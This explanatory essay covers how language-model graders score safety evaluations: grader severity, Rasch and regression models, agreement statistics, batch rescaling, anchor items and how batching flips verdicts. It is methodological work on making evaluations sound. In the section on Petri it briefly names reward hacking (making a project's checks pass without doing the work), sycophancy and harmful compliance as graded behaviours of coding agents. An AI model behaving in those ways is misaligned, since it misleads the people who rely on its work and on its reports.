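One severity value per grader was too simple because severity also varied by question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each pair of grader and question, and 30 of the 90 were statistically significant. All nine models were especially ready to say yes to the general question of whether a comment was hate speech, but they were generally more reluctant than expected on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of people and models agreed that it called for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models considered it genocidal. A safety grader might likewise be strict about an answer's tone and lenient about its most dangerous content, and an average over both would hide this.

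Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. A single correlation with human scores would have combined all these differences into one number.

The thresholds show whether raters use the answer scale as intended. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so at least one of the middle answers is never the most likely, however hateful the comment. The models still agreed fairly well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.76. Agreement statistics may therefore not reveal that a grader uses only some of the points on a five-point scale.

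A Rasch model also predicts every individual score, and its errors can indicate which cases are difficult to judge consistently. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch models separately to the scores that 17 small language models and eight people gave 1,600 news summaries. They estimated how difficult each summary was to judge on each criterion from how far the scores were from the predictions. The two groups' estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for quality but only 0.15 for difficulty. When the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven larger language models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for difficulty. Evaluators who send people only the transcripts on which graders disagree may therefore miss the cases that people find hard.

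### Regression models of graders

Dubois and colleagues approach the problem through regression. They start with the ordered logistic regression that they use to estimate the steps between scores, and add terms for whatever might influence a score. In outline:

P(score ≤ k) = σ(c_k − φ)

φ = grader effect + target-model effect + (grader × target-model) effect

φ is the hidden quantity behind the score, c_k is the cutpoint between k and k + 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The grader effect is severity, and the target-model effect is how much higher one model's answers score than another's after allowing for the grader. The final term measures whether a grader is especially harsh or lenient towards a particular model, for example because it is grading its own answers. Researchers can add terms for other influences, such as the length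 of an answer.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of scoring 7 or more from one grader. With a grader whose effect is higher by 1, the chance is 54%. For an answer that started at 1%, the same difference raises the chance only to about 3%. Severity therefore changes harmful rates most when many answers are near the threshold.

Because the method is Bayesian, each term starts with a range of plausible values (the prior), which the data then narrow. This produces a probability distribution for each effect, which shows an evaluator how sure she should be that one grader is harsher than another. A correlation coefficient gives neither the size of that difference nor its uncertainty. The grader × target-model term is especially useful for rankings because it estimates how much harsher a grader is on some models than on others, which can change their order.

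The regression and the Rasch model are closely related. Both can estimate severity when graders have not all scored the same items, provided that the items overlap enough to link the graders. They differ mainly in how researchers respond when the data do not fit. A regression modeller would usually add a term. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept being measured, and may respond by rewriting a question.

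### Agreement on safety transcripts

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used an ordered regression of this kind to study Petri, in which one model stages a scenario to draw out bad behaviour from the target model. They averaged the scores of three graders (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) before fitting the regression, so it has no term for the grader. They report agreement among the graders separately. The three behaviours they studied all concern coding agents, and one of them, reward hacking, means making a project's checks pass without doing the work.

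| Score | Alpha, all three | Spearman, GLM and Kimi | Spearman, GLM and MiniMax | Spearman, Kimi and MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (160 transcripts) | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Reward hacking (240) | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy (240) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

GLM and Kimi ranked the transcripts almost identically, while MiniMax often differed from both. Averaging the three therefore counts nearly the same ranking twice. That ranking may be better than MiniMax's, but Slater and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so their results cannot show whether it is.

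The graders also scored how realistic each scenario was, with alpha values between −0.04 and 0.15. Slater and colleagues attribute the low values to the scores lying in a narrow band, not to poor agreement. Alpha can be low even when graders give similar scores. If one grader gives four transcripts 8, 8, 9 and 9, and another gives them 9, 8, 8 and 9, they never differ by more than one point on a ten-point scale, but alpha (with squared differences) is only 0.125, because the transcripts' scores vary so little that one-point differences lower it sharply. Even so, the scores are nearly useless for deciding which of these scenarios is more realistic. To find out whether the graders can recognise an unrealistic scenario, an evaluator would have to show them some.

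### When people disagree too

Reference labels also have reliability problems. In Keough's audit, the mean kappa between pairs of human raters was 0.58 on the yes/no verdict, excluding one pair for which Keough considered kappa undefined because one rater gave every shared item the same label. Counting that pair as zero lowers the mean to 0.52. On the five-point sycophancy scale, the mean kappa was only 0.21. Some of the difference could come from the statistic, since unweighted kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 on the same item as a complete disagreement.

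The grader's agreement with people was similarly lower for scores than for verdicts. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.78 on the verdict, but its sycophancy scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23 with the average human rating. A good result on yes/no verdicts therefore does not show that a grader's scores measure how bad each response is.

People and the grader also seem to have understood the rubric differently. It asked for separate scores for flattering the user and for failing to refuse. People's scores for the two correlated at 0.71, so they treated them as almost the same thing, while the grader's correlated at 0.07. In the larger sample of 1,200 responses, three other language models also separated the two more than people did. If the rubric was meant to measure two separate things, the graders may have followed it more closely than the human reference labels did.

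The human results are weak evidence on their own. The five raters were Keough and four others, three of whom were family members. Keough chose the 73 responses because the grader's votes on them were split, so agreement on ordinary responses may well be higher.

A grader's correlation with people is harder to interpret when people disagree with each other. On Sunkavalli's English essays, the best models correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained rater, while a second trained rater correlated at 0.62 to 0.77 with the first. A correlation of 0.6 can therefore be close to what another person would achieve. The best models' errors, though, were smaller than the second rater's on only one of the four sets.

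### Agreement without accuracy

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether scores improve when rewriting the unclear parts of a rubric makes graders agree more. Five graders from three companies scored news summaries, medical conversations and chat responses. For each rubric, the researchers found the clauses on which the graders disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. The rewriting did not use human ratings, so the researchers could check the results against them afterwards.

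On the news summaries, alpha among the graders rose by 0.069, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. Agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's rank correlation, changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. The graders agreed more with each other but not detectably more with the experts, although the second interval allows for a small improvement.

Han and Kim also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest of the rubric. This improved agreement among the graders much less than the targeted rewriting did, but the scores ended up slightly closer to the experts' (0.516 against 0.494), a difference that could be due to chance. On the medical conversations and chat responses, the targeted rewriting did not raise alpha by 0.05, the minimum effect Han and Kim had set in advance, so the main result comes from one of the three datasets.

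This could happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose graders disagree about the poisoner story because the rubric does not mention fiction. The evaluator adds a sentence telling them to treat fiction as harmless, and every grader then gives the story a 1. The graders now agree perfectly, but all their scores are further from the chemist's 9 than before.

Graders can also share a bias without any rewriting. On the general hate-speech question in Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the language models agreed with each other more than the people did (alpha of 0.86 versus 0.66), but their average weighted kappa with the median human answer was 0.70, the lowest of the ten questions. The researchers suggest that safety training has taught the models to flag any negative language near a mention of an identity group. If so, adding similarly trained models to the panel would increase confidence in the same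 mistake.

Disagreement between graders is more informative than agreement. If one grader gives a transcript a 3 and another gives it a 9, the evaluator knows without any human labels that at least one grader is wrong or the rubric is unclear. If both give it a 3, a person still has to check whether 3 is right.

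## Rescaling scores within a batch

Two graders can rank models similarly and still give them very different scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training models with rubric-based rewards, GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same responses from eleven models. Their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84, but one model got 33.7 from the first grader and 54.1 from the second. An evaluator combining batches from a harsh grader with batches from a lenient one will want to remove that difference first.

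Batch rescaling is a common way to try to correct for a grader's severity. It transforms each score using statistics of its own batch, such as the minimum, mean or spread. It is appealing largely because it needs no human labels or extra grading. But those statistics depend on both the grader's severity and how harmful the answers in the batch are, and the formulas cannot separate the two.

### Three formulas

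Min-max rescaling sends the lowest score in the batch to 0 and the highest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

A z-score counts how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the batch mean:

z = (x − m) / s

Here m is the mean of the batch and s is its standard deviation. Except where noted, the examples below compute s by dividing by n, the number of scores. Some software divides by n − 1, which makes every z-score slightly closer to zero.

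Rank rescaling uses only a score's position r in the sorted batch, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest. Tied scores share the average of their positions:

x′ = (r − 1) / (n − 1)

Quantile rescaling then replaces each position with the value at the same position in a chosen distribution, such as a bell curve.

All three methods keep the order of the scores within a batch. Min-max rescaling and z-scores also keep the relative sizes of the gaps, because within one batch both have Stevens's form ax + b. But a and b change from batch to batch, so the new values do not show a batch's level (whether the raw scores were near 2 or near 9) or its spread (how far apart they were). Rank rescaling also discards the relative sizes of the gaps, so 1, 2, 10 and 1, 9, 10 both become 0, 0.5, 1. With any of the three methods, an evaluator can compare answers from different batches only if she knows something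 about the batches themselves.

### The running example, rescaled

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 7, 9, 10 |
| Min-max | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875, 1 |
| Z-scores | −1.60, −0.27, −0.27, 1.07, 1.07 | −1.60, −0.56, 0.14, 0.84, 1.18 |
| Ranks | 0, 0.375, 0.375, 0.875, 0.875 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

The old threshold of 7 becomes 0.667 on the 0-1 scale. If the evaluator applies it to the min-max scores, 40% of the answers in each batch count as harmful, compared with 0% in batch 1 and 60% in batch 2 on the raw scores. The two "harmful" answers in batch 1 have raw scores of 3. The poisoner story in batch 2 has a raw score of 7, but its rescaled score is 0.625, so it now counts as harmless.

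She could avoid this by rescaling the threshold with each batch's formula. In batch 1, a 7 becomes (7 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 3, which no answer can reach, and in batch 2 it becomes 0.625, which the story just reaches. This restores the original 0% and 60%, but only by undoing the rescaling.

Ranks also give 40% for both batches, almost regardless of the grader's scores. Five untied scores always become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so two of the five are above 0.667 whatever the answers contain.

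Under z-scores, a 3 in batch 1 (1.07) outranks a 9 in batch 2 (0.84). If the evaluator flags every answer at least one standard deviation above its batch mean, she flags two in batch 1 and one in batch 2, so batch 1 looks worse even though none of its scores is above 3. The problem is even clearer when a batch has a single bad answer among refusals. The 10 in a batch of 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 and the 2 in a batch of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 both have a z-score of exactly 2.

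Rescaled scores are suited to comparing transcripts within a batch. For example, a reviewer with time for two transcripts from each of thirty attacks can take the two highest-scoring ones in each batch, although she would pick the same two using the raw scores. Some reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), use the same z-score formula to standardise rewards within a group of answers to one prompt. The aim there is to favour the better answers in each group, so losing the group's overall level matters less than it does in a safety report.

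### Batches with nothing to separate

Suppose five answers are equally harmful and all deserve a 2, but noise in the grading produces scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Min-max rescaling turns these into 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The answers now cover the whole scale, and the one graded 3 is over the threshold. Its z-score is 1.58, higher than the 1.18 for the 10 in batch 2.

If the evaluator grades the batch again, the 0 and the 1 will probably go to different answers. No raw score would have moved by more than a point or two, but an answer's rescaled score may have gone from the bottom of the scale to the top.

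Min-max rescaling always produces at least one 0 and one 1 unless every score in the batch is the same. Larger batches do not help, because noise is more likely to produce an extreme score when there are more scores. If every score is the same, the min-max and z-score formulas both divide zero by zero, and the software must drop the batch or fill in an arbitrary value. In a safety evaluation this will happen most often when a model refuses everything, so dropping such batches removes the model's best results.

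### The argument for subtracting the batch mean

Batch rescaling nevertheless has a serious argument behind it, with three premises:

1. A score is the sum of the answer's quality (here, how harmful it is), the grader's severity, and noise.
2. Each batch has one grader, so severity adds the same amount to every score in it.
3. All batches have the same average harm.

Write the first premise as x = h + b + e, where h is harm, b is severity and e is noise. The mean of a batch is then the mean of h, plus b, plus the mean of e. Subtracting it from a score leaves

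x − m = (h − mean of h) + (e − mean of e)

and the severity b has gone. By the third premise, the mean of h is the same in every batch, so subtracting it moves all answers by the same amount and leaves them comparable. Dividing by the standard deviation extends the argument to graders who stretch or compress the scale, but then the batches must also have the same spread of harm.

The method works on the four answers that graders A and B both scored in the previous section. Grader B gave each answer two points less than grader A did. After subtracting each grader's mean, both sets of scores become −2.75, −0.75, 1.25 and 2.25. The third premise was true by construction because both graders scored the same answers.

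The first premise is only roughly true. In Sunkavalli's essays, severity appeared to change along the scale, and in Sachdeva and Boudol's study it changed with the question and with the group that a comment targeted. Subtracting one number per batch does not remove these variations.

The second premise holds in most safety evaluations, but often because one grader scores everything. In that case the severity b is the same in every batch, so subtracting batch means removes only differences in harm and some noise. The argument applies when the grader, its version or its prompt changes between batches.

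The third premise usually fails because evaluators tend to sort their batches by something that matters. If each batch holds one model's answers, every model gets a mean of exactly 0, and the evaluator can no longer make the comparison she wanted. If she sorts by hazard, a model that gives away chemical information but protects personal data gets the same average for both. If she sorts by attack, a jailbreak that nearly always works gets the same average as one that never does. In the running example, subtracting the means removes a gap of 4.4 points, and if one grader scored both batches, none of that gap was due to differences in grader severity.

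Shuffling answers into batches at random makes the third premise approximately true. The average harm of a random batch differs from the overall average by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of harm across answers. If σ is 2.9, about the spread of batch 2, the difference is 1.3 points for batches of five and 0.3 for batches of 100. If graders differ by two points, subtracting the mean is clearly worthwhile for batches of 100, but for batches of five it replaces that error with one more than half as large.

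However, an evaluator who only wants to compare models may not need to rescale if every grader scores an equal share of each model's answers, because severity then adds the same amount to every model's average. *ELQA* (Behzad, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2023) used such a balanced design. For each question about English, its raters scored answers from all five sources, two human and three automatic. On both criteria, the raw averages and the z-scores put the sources in the same order.

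### Evidence from human ratings of translations

Researchers in machine translation have tested z-scores on human raters far more thoroughly than anyone has tested them on language-model graders. The best evidence for z-scores comes from *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). The Google team collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in translations from English into German and Chinese. Three translators rated every system's version of each document.

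The researchers then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and ranked the translation systems in each. They measured how often two studies with the same design agreed, meaning that every statistically significant difference in the first pointed the same way in the second. They compared unadjusted scores, z-scores for each rater, and two milder adjustments that multiply each rater's scores by a constant. Z-scores gave the most stable rankings in both languages.

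How much z-scores helped depended on how the work was divided among raters. Riley and colleagues recommend having one rater score all the systems' versions of a document and giving raters equal workloads. The gain from z-scores was mostly modest under this design, though larger in small German studies. It was greater when a few raters did most of the scoring, or when the simulation assigned translations without regard to which system had produced them. This fits the arithmetic above, since a balanced design already cancels much of the effect of rater severity. Having one rater score all versions of a document roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings compared with no grouping. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because they help most when researchers don't follow the paper's other advice.

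A stable ranking can still be wrong, and so can a repeatable grader. Riley and colleagues warn that reducing a ranking's variance could bias it away from the true ranking, which is unknown. They did not study how to measure the quality of a single system.

*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) examines a case of unbalanced batches. WMT is an annual machine translation conference that ranks systems using human ratings from 0 to 100. WMT converts these ratings to z-scores for each annotator, or sometimes for each annotation task. Annotators used to see isolated sentences from almost every system. In 2019, WMT began showing some annotators whole documents, so a task of about 100 sentences could no longer include every system.

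Knowles illustrates the consequence with batches of four sentences, dividing by n − 1 to compute s. A raw score of 50 has a z-score of 0 in a batch of 25, 50, 50, 75. Its z-score is 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50, 75 and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75, 100. The batches may differ because the annotators differ in severity, or because one batch contained a terrible translation and another an excellent one. If two annotators have scored entirely different sentences, we cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

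To see whether this mattered in practice, Knowles removed the human translations that WMT had included among the systems and recalculated the z-scores. If z-scores only corrected for annotators, the remaining systems should have kept their order. The order changed in 18 of 25 rankings with document context and 4 of 21 without it. The groups of systems that WMT reports as significantly different changed in 12 of the 25 rankings with context and 1 of the 21 without it.

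Lowering the scores of the human translations, instead of removing them, had similar effects. In the 2020 English-German ranking, Knowles divided those scores by 1.5, and one system scored significantly worse than another. Dividing them by 2 made the same system score significantly better than the other, although neither system's ratings had changed.

Most of the changes were small, and Knowles chose the German example because it was dramatic. The test shows that the z-scores also depended on which systems had shared a batch, but it doesn't show that raw averages would have been more accurate. Raw averages pass the test automatically, because removing one system doesn't change the others' averages, but they keep every difference in severity.

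Publishing both raw and standardised scores lets readers see where rescaling changes the ranking. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports both, and the two rankings differed more in its multimodal condition than in its text-only one.

### Scaling by fixed references

Instead of the ends of the rubric's scale, fixed-reference scaling can use the scores of named reference models on the same evaluation:

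scaled score = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here, s is the target model's score, f is the lower reference and h is the upper one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, uses this formula to put results from different benchmarks on one scale before averaging them. A model that matches the lower reference gets 0 and one that matches the upper reference gets 1. Reflection does not clip scores outside that range, so a model can score below 0 or above 1.

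If two reference models have mean harm scores of 2 and 8, rescaling those scores to 0 and 1 changes batch 1's mean from 2.2 to 0.03 and batch 2's from 6.6 to 0.77. The difference between the batches remains, and adding a third batch would not change either rescaled mean.

Fixed references can also remove a grader's severity, if the same grader scores the reference models' answers. A grader that takes two points off every answer lowers s, f and h by 2 each, and these shifts cancel when one score is subtracted from another. Unlike subtracting a batch mean, this does not require the target models to be equally harmful. If the evaluator copies f and h from an old report that used a different grader, instead of having the new grader score the reference answers again, the difference in severity stays in the result.

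If the upper reference drops from 8 to 6, batch 2's rescaled score rises from 0.77 to 1.15, although none of its answers has changed. Reflection replaced its upper reference with stronger models during development, and warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references. References that are close together also magnify noise. With f at 2 and h at 2.5, a change of 0.1 in the raw mean becomes a change of 0.2 in the rescaled score. Reflection's confidence intervals hold the references fixed, so they exclude uncertainty about f and h.

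The constants can also come from the rubric, as in *MetaRubric* (2026), which rescales scores used as training rewards. An answer that meets every criterion gets 1, and the rubric's criteria and weights, not the other answers, determine where 0 falls. If a rubric had two requirements worth 3 and 2 points and a prohibition worth 4, an answer that met the first requirement but broke the prohibition would get (3 − 4) / (3 + 2), or −0.2, before any clipping. Because the constants change with the weights, scores from two reports are comparable only if both use the same weights.

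### Anchor items

Anchor items are answers that every grader scores, which lets an evaluator estimate how severe each grader is. Suppose grader A gives three anchors 3, 6 and 9, and grader B gives them 1, 4 and 7. B scores each anchor two points lower, so the evaluator adds 2 to all of B's other scores. This works even if B's batch contains far more harmful answers than A's, because the correction does not use the batch mean. The correction puts both graders on A's scale, but the anchors need reference labels to show whether that scale is right.

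In 2022, WMT had human annotators for six language pairs score a shared set of about 100 sentences in addition to their other work. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, propose computing each annotator's mean and standard deviation on the shared set and using them to standardise that annotator's other scores. Differences in these means and standard deviations then come from the annotators, not from the sentences they happened to receive.

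Rescaling with constants from the shared set also keeps each annotator's own scores in order, so their rank correlation with the raw scores is always 1. Separate z-scores for each batch can change the order, because a 60 in an easy batch and a 60 in a hard one will usually become different values. Knowles and Lo compared annotators' raw scores with their batch z-scores and found rank correlations as low as 0.76, although most were above 0.9.

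Anchors cannot correct every difference between annotators. One annotator of the Japanese translations never scored below 52, and another put all 100 scores between 83 and 87. Shifting and stretching their scores gives these annotators the same mean and spread as everyone else, but doesn't change the shape of their distributions. It also doesn't resolve disagreement about which translations are better, and on the Japanese set the median rank correlation between two annotators was only 0.25.

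Some distortions are also nonlinear. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) simulates a grader whose errors a linear correction cannot fully correct. Leaving aside noise and a bonus for some wordy answers, this grader's score rises by 1.14 when true quality rises from 2 to 3, but by only 0.94 when it rises from 4 to 5. With enough anchors along the scale, an evaluator can fit a curve instead of a straight line.

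The anchors should cover the range of answers that the grader will score. WMT's shared sets contained none of the deliberately corrupted translations that WMT uses to check annotators' attention. Annotators mostly scored those translations near 0, far below what the shared sets could have predicted. Similarly, a safety evaluator whose anchors are all refusals would learn little about how her grader scores answers that contain working instructions.

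Graders may also become more or less severe as they work. Knowles and Lo found that annotators who had just seen corrupted sentences in a document scored its intact sentences an average of 1.9 points lower than they had scored the same sentences in the uncorrupted version. Anchors graded separately would not reveal such a shift.

WMT had to pay 17 people to score the shared Japanese set, and half of them then did at most four more tasks. Running a language-model grader on another 100 answers is cheap by comparison, although getting reference labels for those answers is not.

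How much the correction matters depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. Sunkavalli estimated each grader's severity on half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from the scores for the other half, and re-ranked the twelve graders by agreement with the human scores. Sixteen pairs of graders changed order, but chance could explain every change. Severity clearly mattered for pass marks, but Sunkavalli could not show that it mattered for choosing between graders.

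### Estimating severity and harm together

Joint models, such as the many-facet Rasch model or the regression in *Skewed Score*, use every answer that more than one grader has scored, instead of choosing a subset as anchors.

A small case shows the difference from batch rescaling. Grader A scores answers P, Q and R, and grader B scores R, S and T:

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
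| Grader A | 2 | 3 | 8 | | |
| Grader B | | | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| A minus its mean | −2.33 | −1.33 | 3.67 | | |
| B minus its mean | | | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint estimate, on A's scale | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Subtracting the batch means gives the same answer, R, a value of 3.67 in one batch and −1 in the other, so it ranks as the most harmful answer in the first and the least harmful in the second. The joint estimate uses R's scores to calculate that B scores two points lower than A, and it places S and T above R. With only one shared answer, any noise in R's scores becomes error in that estimate, so a real evaluation needs many shared answers.

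Without shared answers, the model cannot separate a grader's severity from the harm of the answers it graded. Raising the harm of every answer in B's batch by one point and lowering B's severity term by one point would leave every predicted score unchanged. The software can still produce estimates, but only by adding an assumption, such as equal average harm in both batches. Equal average harm is the third premise of the argument for batch rescaling, and using a more elaborate model provides no evidence for it.

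*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that joint models typically assume a rater's severity is the same for every subject and independent of the order of rating. Sachdeva and Boudol's extra terms relax the first kind of assumption, but each term needs more overlapping scores to estimate. The precision of the results is also worth checking, and Cong and colleagues report a reliability statistic that compares the estimated differences between items with the measurement error. If the error is as large as the differences, correcting for severity will not make the order of the answers trustworthy.

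## Grading several items in one prompt

Batch rescaling changes scores after the grader has given them, but if an evaluator puts several answers into one prompt, the raw scores can depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose she sends the grader all five answers in batch 2 and asks for five scores. Before it scores the poisoner story, which comes third, the grader has read the other four answers and given the first two a 2 and a 5. If those answers or scores affect the 7 it gives the story, no later transformation can recover the score the story would have received alone.

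Evaluators grade several items in one prompt to save money, because 25 answers then need only one copy of the rubric. Pipal and colleagues, whom Xie and Alanwar (2026) cite in *Judged in Company*, found that batches of 25 to 100 texts cut the token costs of annotation by more than 80% and lost less than 2 points of accuracy. Xie and Alanwar tested whether an item gets the same verdict whatever else is in the prompt, which accuracy does not measure.

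### Separability

Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if its verdict on an item never depends on the item's context, which has three parts:

- Membership is which other items (the neighbours) share the prompt.
- Order is the sequence in which the neighbours appear.
- The slot is the item's own position.

Y_i(c) is the score the grader gives item i in context c. The requirement is that Y_i(c) = Y_i(c′) for every item i and all contexts c and c′. Separable decisions are a weaker requirement, because a score can move from 8 to 9 without changing the decision at a threshold of 7.

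Ordinary language models do not guarantee either, since each score can depend on everything before it. In one example, a student's answer to a biology question closely matched the reference answer. The small model Qwen3-4B marked it correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two random batches, and correct in a third. It gave each verdict a probability of at least 85%, so its confidence did not show that the verdict depended on the batch.

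### The same items in different batches

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each: rating harm in social-media comments, marking short science answers, and predicting the star ratings of reviews. Five open-weight models with 4-9 billion parameters graded every item both alone and in three random groupings, each of which split a task's items into 80 prompts of 25. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not explain any differences between an item's grades.

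Small changes to a prompt can also flip decisions, so the researchers tested the effects of renaming the items' labels, rewording the instruction, and running the same prompts one at a time instead of together. On harm and short-answer grading, the most disruptive of these changes flipped 4.2–8.4% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Randomly regrouping the items into prompts flipped 11–22%. Yet the AUROC of multi-item grading against human labels differed from that of single-item grading by only −0.033 to +0.010.

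These are the harm results for four of the models. A comment counts as harmful at level 2 or above on a scale of 0 to 4.

| Grader | Decisions flipped by a new partition | Flipped by the most disruptive small change | AUROC, alone → batched | Flagged as harmful, alone → batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 0.781 → 0.777 | 58% → 60% |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0% | 4.4% | 0.827 → 0.835 | 49% → 31% |
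| Granite | 15.7% | 5.9% | 0.824 → 0.834 | 59% → 43% |
| GLM-4 | 16.2% | 6.5% | 0.805 → 0.772 | 48% → 48% |

Gemma-4's AUROC was slightly better when it graded comments in batches, but the share it flagged as harmful fell by 18 percentage points, a relative drop of more than a third. An evaluator who checked only AUROC would have missed this. GLM-4 flagged 48% of comments whether it graded them individually or in batches, but dividing the comments into different batches changed about one in six of its decisions.

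### Why small shifts flip many decisions

A grader can be equally accurate alone and in batches yet give different verdicts on many individual items. Suppose it is wrong on 25% of items either way. If it is wrong on the same items both times, no verdicts differ. If only 18% of items are wrong both times, another 7% are wrong only when graded alone and 7% only when graded in batches, so 14% of verdicts differ.

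Xie and Alanwar use a threshold model to explain why these flips are so common. Each decision compares a hidden score with a threshold. The hidden scores follow a bell curve, and D is the share of their variance that comes from the context. If the threshold is at the median, the share of decisions that differ between two random contexts is

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

When D is 1%, 4.5% of decisions flip, and when D is 10%, 14.4% do. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of D because the number of items close enough to cross the threshold depends on the typical size of a shift, which is a standard deviation. A context that contributes 1% of the variance has a standard deviation one tenth that of the overall scores. The loss in AUROC is proportional to D itself, so it is much harder to notice.

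Fewer decisions flip when the threshold is far from the median, as it will be if a target model refuses most requests. If only 5% of answers are above the threshold, the predicted flip rate is about 1.2% for the same D of 1%. But in half of those flips an answer loses its harmful label, which affects about 12% of flagged answers. Others replace them, so 5% of answers are still flagged, but the list a reviewer would read changes.

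### Order, slot and membership

To separate the three parts of the context, Xie and Alanwar changed some and held others fixed. Granite's average results on harm show how this works:

| What changes | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| Order, slot and membership (a new partition) | 15.5% |
| Order and slot (the same 25 comments, reshuffled) | 13.4% |
| Order and membership (the same slot, new neighbours) | 13.3% |

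Reshuffling does not change which items share a prompt, so the main effect of membership is the difference between the first two rows, 2.1 points, or about 14% of the flips. The main effect of the slot is the difference between the first and third rows, also about 14%. Most of the remaining flips come from the order of the neighbouring items.

Across the models and both tasks, order accounted for 62-80% of the flips and membership for 0-14%. Membership mattered more for the hidden scores, accounting for 11-22% of the variation between partitions in a later experiment with more reshuffling. Keeping the same answers together in every run therefore removes only a small part of the problem unless the evaluator also fixes their order. Fixing the order makes the results repeatable, but they still depend on which order the evaluator chose.

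The grader's own earlier verdicts are part of the reason its decisions depend on the rest of the batch. Xie and Alanwar stopped the models just before they wrote a score, edited the preceding text, and checked which score came next. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7-23% of decisions, and replacing only the neighbouring items' texts changed 9-26%. Reordering changed 4.0% of decisions for items in the first slot, which have no verdicts before them, compared with 9.9-11.8% in the other slots tested. An earlier score can also enter a prompt as a tag left on a revised answer, an example given in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026).

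A similar problem can occur with a single answer if the grader judges it on several criteria at once, as Petri's grader does. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging all criteria in one prompt was less accurate than judging each separately in seven of eight settings. The smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, became more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially if it was early or in the middle of the rubric. The larger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

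### What voting leaves

Grading each batch in several orders and taking the majority verdict for each item removes only some of the flips between two partitions. Voting over three orders left 71-76% of the flips, and voting over nine left 52-60% but took nine times as many grading calls as a single order. Voting cannot remove the main effect of membership, because the items in the batch stay the same. Even without that effect, flips would fall slowly as votes were added, because a majority vote ignores how far each score is from the threshold. The threshold model predicts that nine votes would still leave 42-45% of the flips in that case.

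Drawing new neighbours for each vote also averages over batch membership, but the result does not converge on the verdict that the item would get alone. When items were graded in one random batch, 10.9-19.8% got a different decision than when graded alone. Taking the majority over fifteen separate batches lowered this disagreement only to 8.4-17.8%. Adjusting the threshold so that batched and single-item grading flagged the same number of items reduced the disagreement after fifteen batches only from 12.6% to 10.4%, averaged over all models and both tasks.

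A single-item verdict is not necessarily correct when it differs from the majority verdict across batches. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict across fifteen batches matched the human label on more than half of the items where the two differed. The advantage of grading one item at a time is that an answer's score cannot depend on which other answers the evaluator tested.

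### Easier tasks and other models

Batching mattered much less on star ratings, which the models predicted very well (AUROC 0.96). A new partition changed the written rating of 16-21% of reviews, but only 2.9-3.9% of decisions about whether a review had at least four stars. Harm is usually less clear-cut to judge. On harm and short answers, even among decisions that a model was sure about when it graded the item alone, 6-21% flipped between partitions.

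Smaller batches reduce disagreement with single-item grading but don't eliminate it. For harm and short answers, 9-16% of decisions differed from single-item grading with five items per prompt, compared with 12-23% with fifty.

Four larger models, with 14-32 billion parameters, changed 6-15% of their decisions under a new partition, 4.2-9.1 percentage points more than under the most disruptive small change. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size. On harm, a new partition flipped 15.5% of decisions for Qwen3-8B, 11.0% for Qwen3-14B and 14.6% for Qwen3-32B. Xie and Alanwar did not test frontier models, so these percentages cannot be assumed to hold for the graders that large AI companies use.

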